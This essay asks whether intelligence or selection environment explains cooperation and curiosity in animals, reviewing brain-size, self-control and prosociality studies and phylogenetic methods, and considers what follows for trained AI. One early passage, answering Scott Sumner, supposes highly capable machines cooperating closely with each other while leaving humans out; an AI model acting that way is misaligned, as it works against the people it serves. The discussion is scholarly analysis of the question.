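# Whether selection environments, rather than intelligence, explain cooperation and curiosity in animals, and what follows for trained AI

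## The inference from clever animals to kind or curious machines

Apes, dolphins, elephants and corvids (the crow family) appear on most lists of the most intelligent animals. Most of them also live in groups, form lasting bonds and help one another. Roth (2015), in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence*, counts corvids, parrots, cetaceans, elephants and primates among the lineages in which high intelligence evolved independently. Osvath et al. point out that corvids, parrots, great apes and dolphins, though distantly related, have similar complex cognition about social and physical matters. Some people infer that intelligence generally brings cooperation or curiosity with it, and then predict that artificial intelligence will become kinder or more inquisitive as it gets smarter.

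The rival view is that the animals' circumstances explain their cooperation and curiosity. Group life, kinship and slow growth may have favoured both these traits and intelligence, in which case a machine trained under different conditions could easily be intelligent without being cooperative or curious.

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits a partner or group. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do, so cooperating leaves the actor worse off in the short run. Prosocial behaviour is a broader term for any act that benefits another individual, whatever the motive. Curiosity means seeking information or novelty without an immediate external reward, and researchers measure it by exploration.

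The economist Scott Sumner has defended a version of the forecast, arguing that agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. A reply to him, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, separates the claim that cooperative entities will dominate the world from the claim that they will cooperate with humans. It gives the first a probability of 90% or more and expresses much less confidence in the second. People mostly know the ethical case against factory farming, for example, yet cost seems to affect how they treat chickens far more than ethical insight does. Highly capable machines might likewise cooperate closely with each other and leave humans out, so any claim about cooperation has to specify with whom.

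### How people judge a more intelligent machine

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), tested whether ordinary people draw this inference. They ran nine studies, filing their analysis plans in advance, and report 3,895 participants in total (the sample sizes they list add up to 3,913). In one of the main designs, each participant read about either a man named Tom or a system named OmegaAI, and learned that experts had found the agent's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be. In another design, the agent started out unintelligent and improved dramatically, Tom through a pill and OmegaAI through a machine-learning breakthrough, and participants rated it before and after.

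Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first design, the difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in moral ratings. In the second, the increase in intelligence raised OmegaAI's moral rating by about 0.9 points more than it raised Tom's.

A smarter machine could well understand moral rules better, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting harm, explaining a judgement) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. Competence ratings rose most, but motivation ratings also rose, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, conventionally a large and a medium effect. When a further 365 people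 estimated the change directly, they expected similar gains in motivation for both agents. They also expected both agents to become more dangerous, so they were not simply complacent.

These beliefs are about imaginary agents that participants read about in written descriptions, and the samples were mainly British. Myers and Everett did not ask about curiosity or establish that anyone was reasoning from animals. They suggest that participants may have applied to these agents a pattern they see in humans, and they leave the animal case for future work.

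### Four explanations of the correlation

Whether the inference is sound depends on why intelligence and cooperation go together in animals, if they do. Each possible explanation implies something different for a trained system, and a few terms from AI make the differences easier to state:

- Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly text that humans wrote.
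- Post-training covers all later training, on demonstrations, ratings or automatically checked results.
- Reinforcement learning is training by reward: the algorithm makes actions that scored well more likely.

All of these change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training environment is the data, tasks, scores and other agents that determine how those numbers change. The counterpart for animals is the selection environment, the ecology and social life that determine which variants reproduce.

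Intelligence may produce cooperation directly, and the primatologist Frans de Waal has given the best-developed account of how. *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008) traces empathy to parental care, because mammals and birds that reacted to their offspring's distress probably left more descendants than those that didn't. The simplest form of empathy is emotional contagion, which takes little thought. Mice respond more strongly to pain when they perceive other mice in pain. De Waal argues that with more cognition, contagion developed into concern for the other and then into taking the other's perspective. His main evidence is consolation, in which a bystander comforts the loser of a fight. Observers have found it in apes, human children and large-brained birds, but de Waal and a colleague found none in monkeys using the protocol they had used for chimpanzees. Santa Fe Institute's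 *Prosocial Primates*, a summary of his argument, restricts the higher forms of empathy to species that distinguish sharply between self and other: humans over the age of two, apes, dolphins and elephants.

If this explanation is right, a more capable model should cooperate more even when its training environment stays the same and nobody has trained it to cooperate. But in de Waal's account, cognition builds on a sensitivity to others that parental care had already put in place, a condition that the forecast about AI tends to omit. A system without that sensitivity would have nothing to build on. A clever agent could also cooperate because it works out that doing so benefits it. De Waal doubts that many animals do this, because the benefits usually arrive too late for them to connect with the original act. A machine that plans further ahead might manage it, though it would then cooperate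 only as long as the benefits lasted.

Causation could also run the other way, from group life to intelligence. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, living in groups poses hard problems, such as keeping track of allies and rivals, and natural selection favoured individuals with the brains to solve them. If so, there is no reason to expect cooperation from a model that becomes intelligent by predicting text or solving mathematics problems, though training among other agents might be different. Orangutans fit poorly with both this hypothesis and the idea that intelligence directly produces cooperation. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, place them among the most intelligent animals and note that they live largely alone. *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, a 2009 review, concludes that the pressures behind the intelligence of both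 groups need further study.

A third possibility is a shared cause, a factor that makes two traits correlate by influencing both, even if neither affects the other. A long childhood is an obvious candidate. When young grow slowly, parents gain by caring for them for years, and the young gain from a brain that can use those years to learn. Such a factor can produce a substantial correlation by itself, as a later numerical example will show. This explanation predicts that the correlation will appear in AI systems whose training contains some common factor, and not in others.

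Human writing is full of both worked solutions and considerate behaviour, so pretraining could teach models both together. Myers and Everett propose a different common factor. They accept that the more capable of today's deployed models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and expect a capable model without it to lack the same alignment. This is plausible, but none of their nine studies tests it.

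Finally, the choice of species and tests may have created most of the apparent link between intelligence and traits such as kindness. Roth's list of independently evolved complex brains also includes octopuses, cichlid fish and some groups of flies, yet people rarely cite flies as evidence that intelligence makes animals kind. Conversely, Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* describes cleaner wrasses, small reef fish that are more willing to help fish they have seen assisting others. Apes, elephants, dolphins and magpies recognise a mark on their own bodies in a mirror. People often take this as a sign of intelligence, while Scientific American's *The Social Genius of Animals* takes it as a sign of social ability, and counting the same result as evidence of both creates part of the correlation between them.

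The same species can appear helpful or indifferent depending on the experimental set-up. De Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, describes experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues at a Ugandan sanctuary, where chimpanzees fetched a stick for a person they barely knew and released a chain so that another chimpanzee could reach food. Two earlier studies, one of which shared two authors with Warneken's, had found that chimpanzees ignored benefits to a partner while pursuing their own. De Waal thinks the earlier set-ups drew the apes' attention to their own gains. If he is right, a species' "cooperation score" partly measures the set-up. If selective evidence of this kind produced the whole correlation, the animal evidence would not support any forecast about AI, and a careless choice of models and benchmarks could produce a similar false correlation among AI systems.

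Several of these explanations can hold at once. Zador and LeCun mention that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups, while males live in looser ones and frequently fight for dominance. The sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain most of this difference. Intelligence may still have a direct effect, but not one strong enough to determine how cooperative an animal will be.

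### Why a trait evolved and how it works

Biologists distinguish two causes when explaining why chimpanzees help each other. The ultimate cause is selection, because ancestors that helped kin, or partners likely to return the favour, left more descendants. The proximate cause is whatever moves a chimpanzee to act when it sees a companion struggling. De Waal calls the separation between the two motivational autonomy, and uses sex as an example. Sexual behaviour evolved because it leads to reproduction, but animals, as far as anyone knows, are unaware of the connection, so the prospect of offspring cannot motivate them. Similarly, biologists class a honeybee's fatal sting against an intruder as altruistic, though the bee's motive is more likely aggression.

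In Warneken's experiments, the chimpanzees helped whether or not they got a reward. De Waal concludes that they were not weighing costs and benefits on the spot. Over many generations, the benefits of helping had outweighed the costs, so selection had left the chimpanzees with a readiness to respond to need.

This matters for AI because a mechanism can arrive by more than one route. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never acquired a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Their target is the fear of machines that seek dominance. The same reasoning applies to the hope of machines that are kind, since on their account neither drive comes with intelligence. What the reasoning cannot show is that the drives are absent. A model trained on an enormous record of human behaviour might acquire something that works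 like human concern, or human rivalry, without any of the evolution that produced it. (Whether human kindness was an accident of evolutionary history is a separate dispute, which belongs with the comparison of selection pressures and training conditions.)

Training that rewards cooperation acts on behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. De Waal distinguishes a spontaneous impulse to help, a habit reinforced by good outcomes, and help based on a prediction of its effects, whether the helper wants to benefit the other or itself. Models with equivalents of any of these could get identical scores in training. The differences would appear only when conditions changed, for example if helping were no longer rewarded.

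### From possible minds to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. It concerns which combinations are possible, whereas the question here is which are likely under given conditions.

Bostrom offers three ways to predict what an AI system will pursue. First, if designers can reliably build in a goal, one can expect the system to pursue it. Developers attempt something like this in post-training. Second, a mind copied from a human template might inherit human motives. Bostrom had detailed emulations of human brains in mind, and warned that the copying could corrupt the motives. His warning applies more strongly to pretraining on human text, which is a much looser kind of copying. Third, he argues that some intermediate aims serve almost any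 final goal, and that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise them. Gathering information is plausibly one of these aims. Intelligence is therefore more likely to directly promote exploration than kindness, although an agent may explore only because information is useful, without seeking it for its own sake.

These distinctions suggest an order for judging the evidence. The first question is whether the traits were measured well, because a correlation between badly measured traits needs no explanation. The second is whether the correlation survives after allowing for shared causes, and what else predicts cooperation and curiosity in animals. The third is whether intelligence has an effect of its own, and the most direct evidence comes from cases where intelligence varied while other conditions stayed roughly the same. The fourth is how much of this animal evidence could carry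 over to AI, which requires comparing selection pressures with training conditions. Tests of trained models come last, but they should count for more than forecasts from animals where the two conflict.

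## Measuring intelligence, cooperation and curiosity across species

To find out whether more intelligent species are more cooperative or more curious, researchers need to score each species on all three traits. No single test suits wolves, parrots and gorillas, so researchers use proxies, and the result can depend on which ones they choose.

### Brains, neurons and test scores

Brain size is the easiest proxy for intelligence to measure, because it can be estimated from a few skulls. Absolute size ranks the largest animals highest (a sperm whale's brain can weigh 9 kilograms), so many researchers use relative size, which compares a species' brain with the size expected for its body mass. But Logan, Avin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Brain Size* that captivity makes some primates heavier and others lighter while generally leaving brain mass unchanged, so a zoo diet can change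 a species' relative brain size.

Other researchers measure the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, by its volume or its ratio to the rest of the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reported results for absolute brain size, relative brain size and both neocortex measures. The set of species varied with the measure, so any disagreement between the results could come from either the measure or the species.

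Neuron counts are a more direct measure of a brain's computing capacity than volume is. Based on Logan and colleagues' figures, a one-gram brain built like a parrot's would contain about twice as many neurons as one built like a rodent's, and about 58% more than one built like a primate's. Brains of equal volume can therefore contain different numbers of neurons, and neurons also differ in their connections and chemistry.

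The alternative is to test behaviour. Logan and colleagues use a definition from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. One puzzle samples very little of that range. A test battery, which gives the same animals several tasks, samples more, but complete batteries are rare. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) draws on a collection of nine tasks covering 39 primate species, but the average species had results for only 2.7 of the tasks. Animals can also have abilities that they don't show in their usual surroundings. Nobody has reported wild rooks using tools, but rooks are very good at it in the laboratory.

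### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species, 23 of them primates. In the A-not-B task, an animal gets used to finding food under one cup. The experimenter then moves the food to another cup in full view, and the animal passes if it goes to the new cup. In the cylinder task, food lies inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to reach in through an open end instead of bumping into the wall in front of it.

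Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores, ahead of relative volume. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also scored higher, but species that lived in larger groups did not. The diet result may not generalize. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review, mentions pheasants that did badly on versions of the cylinder task but ate a wider range of foods.

It is also unclear what these tests measure. Psychologists traditionally used "self-control" to mean choosing a larger, later reward over a smaller, immediate one, according to *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015). Neither task involves that choice. The cylinder task only requires the animal to hold back a movement, which *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* ranks among the least taxing forms of control.

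Dunbar and Shultz analysed five tasks that earlier researchers had presented as tests of inhibition and had given to the same seven species. Scores on the A-not-B task clustered with willingness to wait for a larger reward. The other three tasks, such as choosing the door that wouldn't knock the food off its shelf, formed a separate cluster, which Dunbar and Shultz interpret as measuring understanding of physical cause and effect. Seven species is a very small sample for this kind of analysis, but Dunbar and Shultz also point to a result in MacLean and colleagues' own data. It shows that A-not-B scores rose with brain size among monkeys and apes but had no significant relationship with it among other mammals (p = 0.71).

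They dispute the finding on group size too. Across 18 primate species, A-not-B scores clustered with group size and with the distance a group travels in a day. When they added the cylinder task, which left 14 species, cylinder scores clustered more with the share of fruit in the diet. An average of the two tasks could therefore hide a link between group size and one of them. However, their method groups variables that rise and fall together without isolating the effect of any one of them. They also made no correction for common descent, arguing that it matters little for these traits. I would not treat either result on group size as settled, but the choice of task clearly matters.

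### Puzzle boxes for carnivores

Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave a harder problem to 140 carnivores of 39 species in nine North American zoos. Each animal had to open a bolt latch on a steel mesh box to reach its favourite food. Forty-nine animals (35%) succeeded, including nine of the 13 bears but none of the five members of the mongoose family. Species with larger brains for their body mass did better. Absolute brain volume alone was not a significant predictor, so the two large comparisons support different measures of brain size.

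Group size did not predict success. Banded mongooses, which live in groups of about 24, did no better than solitary black bears or wolverines. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out much. Its 95% interval ran from −0.3 to 0.2 per additional group member on a log-odds scale, so ten more group members could have multiplied the odds of success by about seven or divided them by about twenty.

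Even a precise result on group size would be weak evidence about cooperation, because a head count can give a loose herd and a stable group the same score. Dunbar and Shultz contrast herds of hoofed animals, whose members readily drift apart during the day, with the stable groups of monkeys and apes, whose members delay feeding or resting to stay together.

### The dispute over brain size

Birds are the hardest case for treating brain size as a measure of intelligence. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that birds with larger brains did better on the cylinder task. *Bird brains* (2017), a commentary on that work, points out that the birds still did as well as primates with much larger brains. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, then tested great tits, whose brains are 3% the volume of a raven's and 0.1% the volume of a chimpanzee's.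 The tits passed 80% of the time, almost as often as corvids and apes.

Logan and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies should be expected because brain regions do not all grow in step with the whole brain, and a small local change can alter behaviour. When researchers inserted the human version of the FOXP2 gene into mice, the mice did better on certain learning tasks with no gross change in brain size. Logan and colleagues also draw a comparison with machine learning, where a program may play Go better on more hardware, but a better algorithm can bring a larger improvement on the same hardware. In a later response to commentators, Montgomery, Currie and Logan add that researchers have tended to study the behaviours that humans consider important.

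They overstate one piece of their evidence when they write that adding the sizes of brain regions significantly improved the predictions in the carnivore study. The improvement was about two points on a measure of fit, and Benson-Amram and colleagues treated models less than two points apart as indistinguishable. That analysis covered only 17 species, and no region was a significant predictor by itself.

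The best defense of brain size as a measure of intelligence comes from research on dogs. In *Leveraging brain–body scaling relationships for comparative studies*, Horschler and MacLean (2019) defend their earlier finding that breeds with heavier brains did better on tests of short-term memory and self-control. All the breeds belong to one species, so differences in how brains are built, like those between parrots and primates, should matter less. However, they used estimated brain weights, and because large breeds have large brains, some other trait of large dogs could explain part of the result.

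Brain size predicts some test scores, mostly among related animals. It is a poor guide to whether a crow is cleverer than a monkey, the kind of comparison people make when they list intelligent species. A correlation between brain size and cooperation would therefore be only indirect evidence about intelligence.

### Cooperation in the field and on paper

Field observers record joint hunting, border patrols, grooming, coalitions and food sharing. The stakes in these cases are real, but observers rarely know what a helper gets in return, and a species with few occasions to help will look uncooperative.

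According to the social brain hypothesis, the version of the social intelligence hypothesis that concerns brain size, species with more complex social lives tend to have larger brains. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (MacLaren, Meng and colleagues, 2024) combined field and captive records with game theory to examine whether larger-brained primates also form networks in which cooperation would spread easily. It used records of who groomed or touched whom but not of mere proximity, since two animals may be close together by chance or because they want the same food.

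They then imagined the animals in each network playing a simple game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing. In each round one randomly chosen animal dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with better chances for those who did well in the game. The newcomer copies the winner's behaviour. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of taking over the group than it would by luck alone. For weak selection, this happens when b/c is greater than a threshold that depends only on the network:

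(b/c)* = τ₂ / (τ₃ − τ₁)

Here τₖ is the average time two random walkers on the network take to meet if they start k random steps apart. Two animals with a short meeting time probably inherited their behaviour from the same source. An animal's rivals for a vacancy are two steps away, and the neighbours who help those rivals are three steps away. Cooperation can spread when an animal's neighbours, one step away, are sufficiently more likely than its rivals' neighbours to share its behaviour. When the threshold is low, cooperation spreads even if the benefit is only modestly larger than the cost.

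MacLaren and colleagues compared 17 species and found that those with larger brains had lower thresholds, after controlling for the number of partners per animal and network clustering. They estimated that doubling brain mass was associated with a threshold about 30% lower (95% interval 3% to 49%). Neither of their two best models included group size.

MacLaren and colleagues calculated how easily cooperation would spread if the animals played this game on a fixed network with only two possible strategies. They did not observe animals cooperating in a social dilemma. They also discarded 13 of the 67 networks because the theory predicted spite in them instead of cooperation. Eleven of the 17 species belong to one subfamily of monkeys, and the analysis does not correct for common descent. In the raw figures, the long-tailed macaque has the lowest threshold with a brain of 64 grams, while the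 chimpanzee, which has the largest brain in the sample, is in the middle. I think the study is a reason to look for a correlation between brain size and cooperation, but weak evidence that one exists.

### Cooperation in experiments

The most common experiment is the prosocial choice task, in which an animal chooses between food for itself alone and food for both itself and a partner. Its own share is the same either way, so a preference for the second option should show concern for the partner. But the animal may just like the side with more food, so the experimenter also has to run the test with no partner present. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, reports that chimpanzees in these studies either chose at random or made the "generous" choice even when no partner was there to benefit.

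Results of prosociality tests vary with the apparatus. According to *Task Differences and Prosociality*, macaques and capuchin monkeys were prosocial when they pulled bars attached to baited shelves, but chimpanzees and tamarins were not. In token-exchange tasks, chimpanzees were prosocial in some studies but not others. These tasks keep the food out of sight, which might help an animal think about its partner instead of its own meal. Horner and colleagues found chimpanzees more generous when paper hid the food, but *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* raises the possibility that the animals had merely learned to associate the wrapper's noise with food. The number of options also matters. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees*, the animals delivered less food to others once a second apparatus gave them a choice of payoffs,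 although they evidently understood how the device worked.

Human children are a useful check because nobody doubts that they can be helpful. In *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, Burkart and Rueth (2013) tested children aged two to five. The children behaved prosocially when they had to give something up to do so, but failed the version that researchers most often use with primates, in which they gave up nothing. Burkart and Rueth attribute the failure to that version's greater demands on attention. If they are right, the standard task partly measures cognitive ability, and this alone could produce a correlation between intelligence and prosociality scores.

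In the group service test, one animal operates a device that brings food within reach of the rest of the group but gets none itself, so the prospect of a reward can't distract it. Typical controls leave the device empty or block the others' access, to check that the animal isn't just playing with the device. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie*, found that the magpies delivered food at high rates without any begging, and gradually stopped in both control conditions. This is good evidence that they responded to whether the others got food, though it doesn't show their motive. A species that helps in fights or shares food only on request could still score zero on this test.

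### Curiosity and its imitations

To measure curiosity, an experimenter usually places an unfamiliar object near an animal and records how soon the animal approaches and how long it explores. To measure fear of novelty, the experimenter puts the object beside familiar food and records how much longer than usual the animal takes to start eating. Curiosity and fear of novelty are not simply opposites, since an animal can fear an object and still investigate it for an hour, or ignore an object it does not fear.

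Each measure is ambiguous. A slow approach may come from fear, lack of interest or a full stomach. A short exploration may mean that the animal was bored, or that it quickly learned all it could. If the object contains food, as the carnivores' boxes did, hunger can be mistaken for curiosity. Fear can also make an animal seem less intelligent, because it will fail a puzzle it is too frightened to touch.

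Some researchers count published reports of a wild bird species eating a new food or using a new foraging technique. Researchers usually treat these innovation counts as a measure of flexible intelligence, although the counts could equally reflect a taste for novelty. When Logan applied the standard method to New Caledonian crows, she found that many of the "innovations" were things the crows did routinely and were new only to the people watching. Logan and colleagues also conclude that innovation counts do not relate predictably to individual tests of flexibility or to brain size.

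### How much direct evidence there is

None of these cross-species comparisons used both a good test of intelligence and a direct measure of cooperation on the same animals. The MacLean and Benson-Amram teams tested cognition, but their only social measure was group size. The MacLaren team used a proxy for each trait.

Results from separate studies show no clear pattern linking intelligence to cooperation. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists rats, pinyon jays and azure-winged magpies among the animals that have shown prosocial tendencies in experiments, and chimpanzees and common ravens among those that have not. Yet ravens matched great apes on the cylinder task, and few people would rank rats above chimpanzees in intelligence. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that bonobos, another great ape, failed both the prosocial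 choice task and the group service test. These failures are hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency for intelligence to bring cooperation. They do not establish that intelligent animals are selfish, because the tests differed and chimpanzees have helped in other experiments, including Warneken's. In humans, Burkart and Rueth found that children with a more advanced understanding of other minds were no more prosocial than other children.

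There is even less evidence on curiosity. The carnivore study comes closest to measuring it, because the puzzle box was a new object. Animals that approached the box sooner were no more likely to open it, nor were those that tried a greater variety of actions. Animals that worked at it longer tended to succeed more often, and this effect was significant when the analysis included only species with at least three tested individuals. This may reflect a link between problem-solving and exploration, or hungry animals may simply succeed more often because they keep trying.

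## Testing whether a shared cause produces the correlation

Even if researchers could reliably score 100 species on both brain size and cooperation, a correlation between the two scores would have several possible explanations. An invented example shows how group life alone could produce the correlation.

Fifty of the species live in groups and fifty live alone. Among the group-living species, 80% have large brains and 80% cooperate. Among the solitary species, both figures are 20%. Within each way of life the two traits are independent, so 80% of the 40 large-brained group-living species cooperate, which makes 32. The other numbers follow in the same way:

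| | Large brain, cooperates | Large brain, does not | Small brain, cooperates | Small brain, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-living | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Solitary | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All species | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Overall, 34 of the 50 large-brained species cooperate (68%), against 16 of the 50 small-brained ones (32%). The correlation is (34 × 34 − 16 × 16) / (50 × 50) = 900 / 2,500 = 0.36. Within each way of life, it is zero, because 32 × 2 − 8 × 8 = 0. A researcher who adjusts for group life by comparing only species that live the same way would correctly conclude that brain size has no direct effect on cooperation.

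### When the records are wrong

Now suppose the field records are wrong, at random, for 20% of the species in each half. They list ten group-living species as solitary and ten solitary species as group-living. The 50 species listed as group-living are therefore a mixture, and each of their numbers is 80% of the table's first row plus 20% of its second:

- large brain, cooperates: 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 2 = 26
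- large brain, does not: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8
- small brain, cooperates: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 = 8
- small brain, does not: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 32 = 8

The correlation among these species is (26 × 8 − 8 × 8) / (34 × 16) = 144 / 544, or about 0.26. The species listed as solitary have the reverse counts and the same correlation. Adjusting for the recorded way of life removes only about a quarter of the original correlation, even though group life caused all of it. Even if only 10% of the records were wrong, a correlation of 0.17 would remain.

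A correlation that survives adjustment doesn't prove a direct effect, because the shared cause may be badly measured or there may be another one that nobody measured. Real records can easily be noisy enough to cause the first problem. *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (Powell, Isler and Barton, 2017) mentions a single study population of yellow baboons whose groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across baboon populations, estimates vary about 20-fold for group size and about 100-fold for home range (the area a group uses). Yet most comparative studies use one average per species.

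### When adjustment removes a real effect

The opposite error is also possible, and the same 100 species can illustrate it. Suppose large brains came first and helped animals keep track of companions, so that 80% of large-brained species took up group life but only 20% of small-brained ones did. Group life then raised the share of species that cooperate from 20% to 80%. Of the 50 large-brained species, 40 live in groups and 32 of those cooperate, while 10 live alone and 2 of those cooperate. Every number in the table is the same as before.

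In this version, a large brain raises the chance of cooperation from 32% to 68% by making group life possible. Adjusting for group life would hide the whole effect. If large brains also promoted cooperation in another way, adjusting would hide only the part of the effect that occurs through group life.

Some researchers think that intelligence does affect group size in primates. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups*, which combined a review of 44 published analyses with an analysis of causal paths, concludes that neocortex size predicts group size. If so, studies that hold group size constant understate the effect of intelligence. But this effect would not automatically carry over to AI. A more capable model would show it only if its capability also brought it into something like group life, and developers largely decide whether that happens.

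### Why related species are not separate evidence

Wolves, jackals and foxes share many traits because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so counting each species separately treats related cases as independent evidence. An earlier study of carnivores suggested that species with large brains for their body size were more often social. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* recounts that this trend disappeared when Finarelli and Flynn (2009) removed the dog family from the data. They also noted that bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains, although most of them are not social.

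In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a method, called independent contrasts, that counts evolutionary changes instead of species. Take four invented species with scores for brain size and cooperation. Species A scores 10 and 7, and its close relative B scores 9 and 8. In another family, C scores 4 and 2, and D scores 3 and 3. Treating these as four separate cases gives a correlation of 0.93. Felsenstein's method works as follows:

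1. Subtract the scores of one close relative from those of the other. A is one point above B on brain size and one point below it on cooperation. The same is true of C and D.
2. Estimate each pair's common ancestor by averaging the two species, which gives 9.5 and 7.5 for one family and 3.5 and 2.5 for the other. (When the branches differ in length, the average gives more weight to the shorter one.)
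3. Subtract one ancestor from the other, for differences of 6 and 5.
4. Divide each difference by the square root of the time it had to build up, since long-separated lineages will drift further apart by chance. If each pair split 1 million years ago, its difference had 2 million years, one on each branch. If the families split 10 million years ago, theirs had 18 million, and the method adds 1 million for the uncertainty about the ancestors.
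5. Correlate the scaled differences, measuring them from zero because the order of subtraction was arbitrary.

The correlation falls to 0.22. Only the ancient split between the families supports a link between larger brains and more cooperation, and in both recent splits the lineage with the larger brain cooperates less.

Phylogenetic regression handles the same problem within a single equation. To predict brain size, for example, a researcher might fit

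log(brain) = a + b₁ log(body mass) + b₂ log(group size) + b₃ (diet) + e

where e is whatever the predictors leave unexplained. Ordinary regression treats e as independent from one species to the next. Phylogenetic regression expects close relatives to have similar values, usually with a covariance of λσ²tᵢⱼ between species i and j. Here tᵢⱼ is the length of evolutionary history the two species share, and σ² is the rate at which the trait drifts. The number λ runs from 0, if relatives are no more alike than other species, to 1, if they are as alike as random drift along the family tree would make them. Powell and colleagues found values close to 1 for primate brains. At exactly 1, the slopes match those from independent contrasts.

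Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) object in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that the usual version of this correction treats adaptation as instantaneous. A lineage that recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have the brain of its fruit-eating ancestors, and in the standard regression, that brain would count as evidence about eating leaves.

Phylogenetic path analysis compares whole causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For each diagram, the researcher works out which traits should be unrelated when certain others are held constant, and tests these predictions with phylogenetic regressions. The researcher then discards the diagrams whose predictions fail and ranks the rest.

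Among the 100 invented species, this procedure would reject a diagram in which brain size and cooperation each cause group life but are otherwise unconnected. That diagram predicts no overall correlation between them, and the actual correlation is 0.36. But the procedure could not distinguish a diagram in which group life causes both traits from one in which large brains cause group life, which then causes cooperation. Both diagrams predict zero correlation within each way of life, so adding more species would not help. Powell and colleagues note more generally that path analysis arranges regression coefficients according to causal hypotheses and cannot discover causes from correlations.

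### Long lives, social learning and a data error

The best-known analysis of brains, social life and life history together is *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* by Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017). They used published databases that, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, cover 184 primate species. They measured social learning from published reports of animals learning from one another, adjusting for how intensively researchers had studied each species. They reported that social learning increased with brain size, lifespan and group size, and that brain size increased with lifespan and group size. They proposed a feedback loop in which large brains, long lives and social living promoted reliance on culture, which in turn favoured still larger brains and longer lives.

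Two years later, in a *Correction* (2019), they reported an error in the body-mass data. Three of the relationships lost their support once they fixed it. Their statistical method produces a large set of plausible slopes, so the share of slopes with the wrong sign indicates how doubtful each relationship is:

| Relationship, allowing for body mass | Species | Slopes with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
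| Social learning and brain size | 150 | 12.7% |
| Brain size and group size | 151 | 9.5% |
| Brain size and lifespan | 112 | 17.3% |
| Brain size and length of youth | 98 | 0.1% |
| Social learning and lifespan | 117 | 0.5% |

The link between brain size and group size reappeared (2.2%) when lifespan was added to the model, which also reduced the sample to 106 species. Group size still predicted social learning.

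The corrected results only partly support slow development as a shared cause. Brain size correlates with a long youth, and social learning with a long life. But the average slope between social learning and length of youth was negative, which fits poorly with the idea that a long youth promotes both large brains and social learning. Large brains also take a long time to grow, so they may be the cause of a long youth rather than the result. Social learning also isn't the same as cooperation, since an animal can learn by watching a rival.

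Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, reject culture as the main explanation. They doubt that primates would live in groups merely to exchange information, because group life is very hard on them. They cite research on female baboons in which foraging skill around weaning predicted lifetime reproductive success. This suggests that the important skills were in place before the main period of socialization.

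### Fruit or friends

Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham published the most prominent challenge to social explanations in 2017. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls finding two earlier studies that contradicted each other, though both claimed to support the social brain hypothesis. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species. The other had analysed different species and found the largest brains in those whose groups contain several breeding males and females.

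DeCasien and her colleagues compared 144 primate species using phylogenetic regression. After allowing for body size, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while mating system, social system and group size did not explain differences in brain size. DeCasien offers two reasons why fruit might matter. It grows in scattered patches and often has a protective skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence. It also supplies more energy than leaves, which would help a species sustain a large brain whatever the brain was for. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), she said that foraging, social structure and cognition had probably evolved together, but treated whether diet or sociality matters more for brain size as a separate question.

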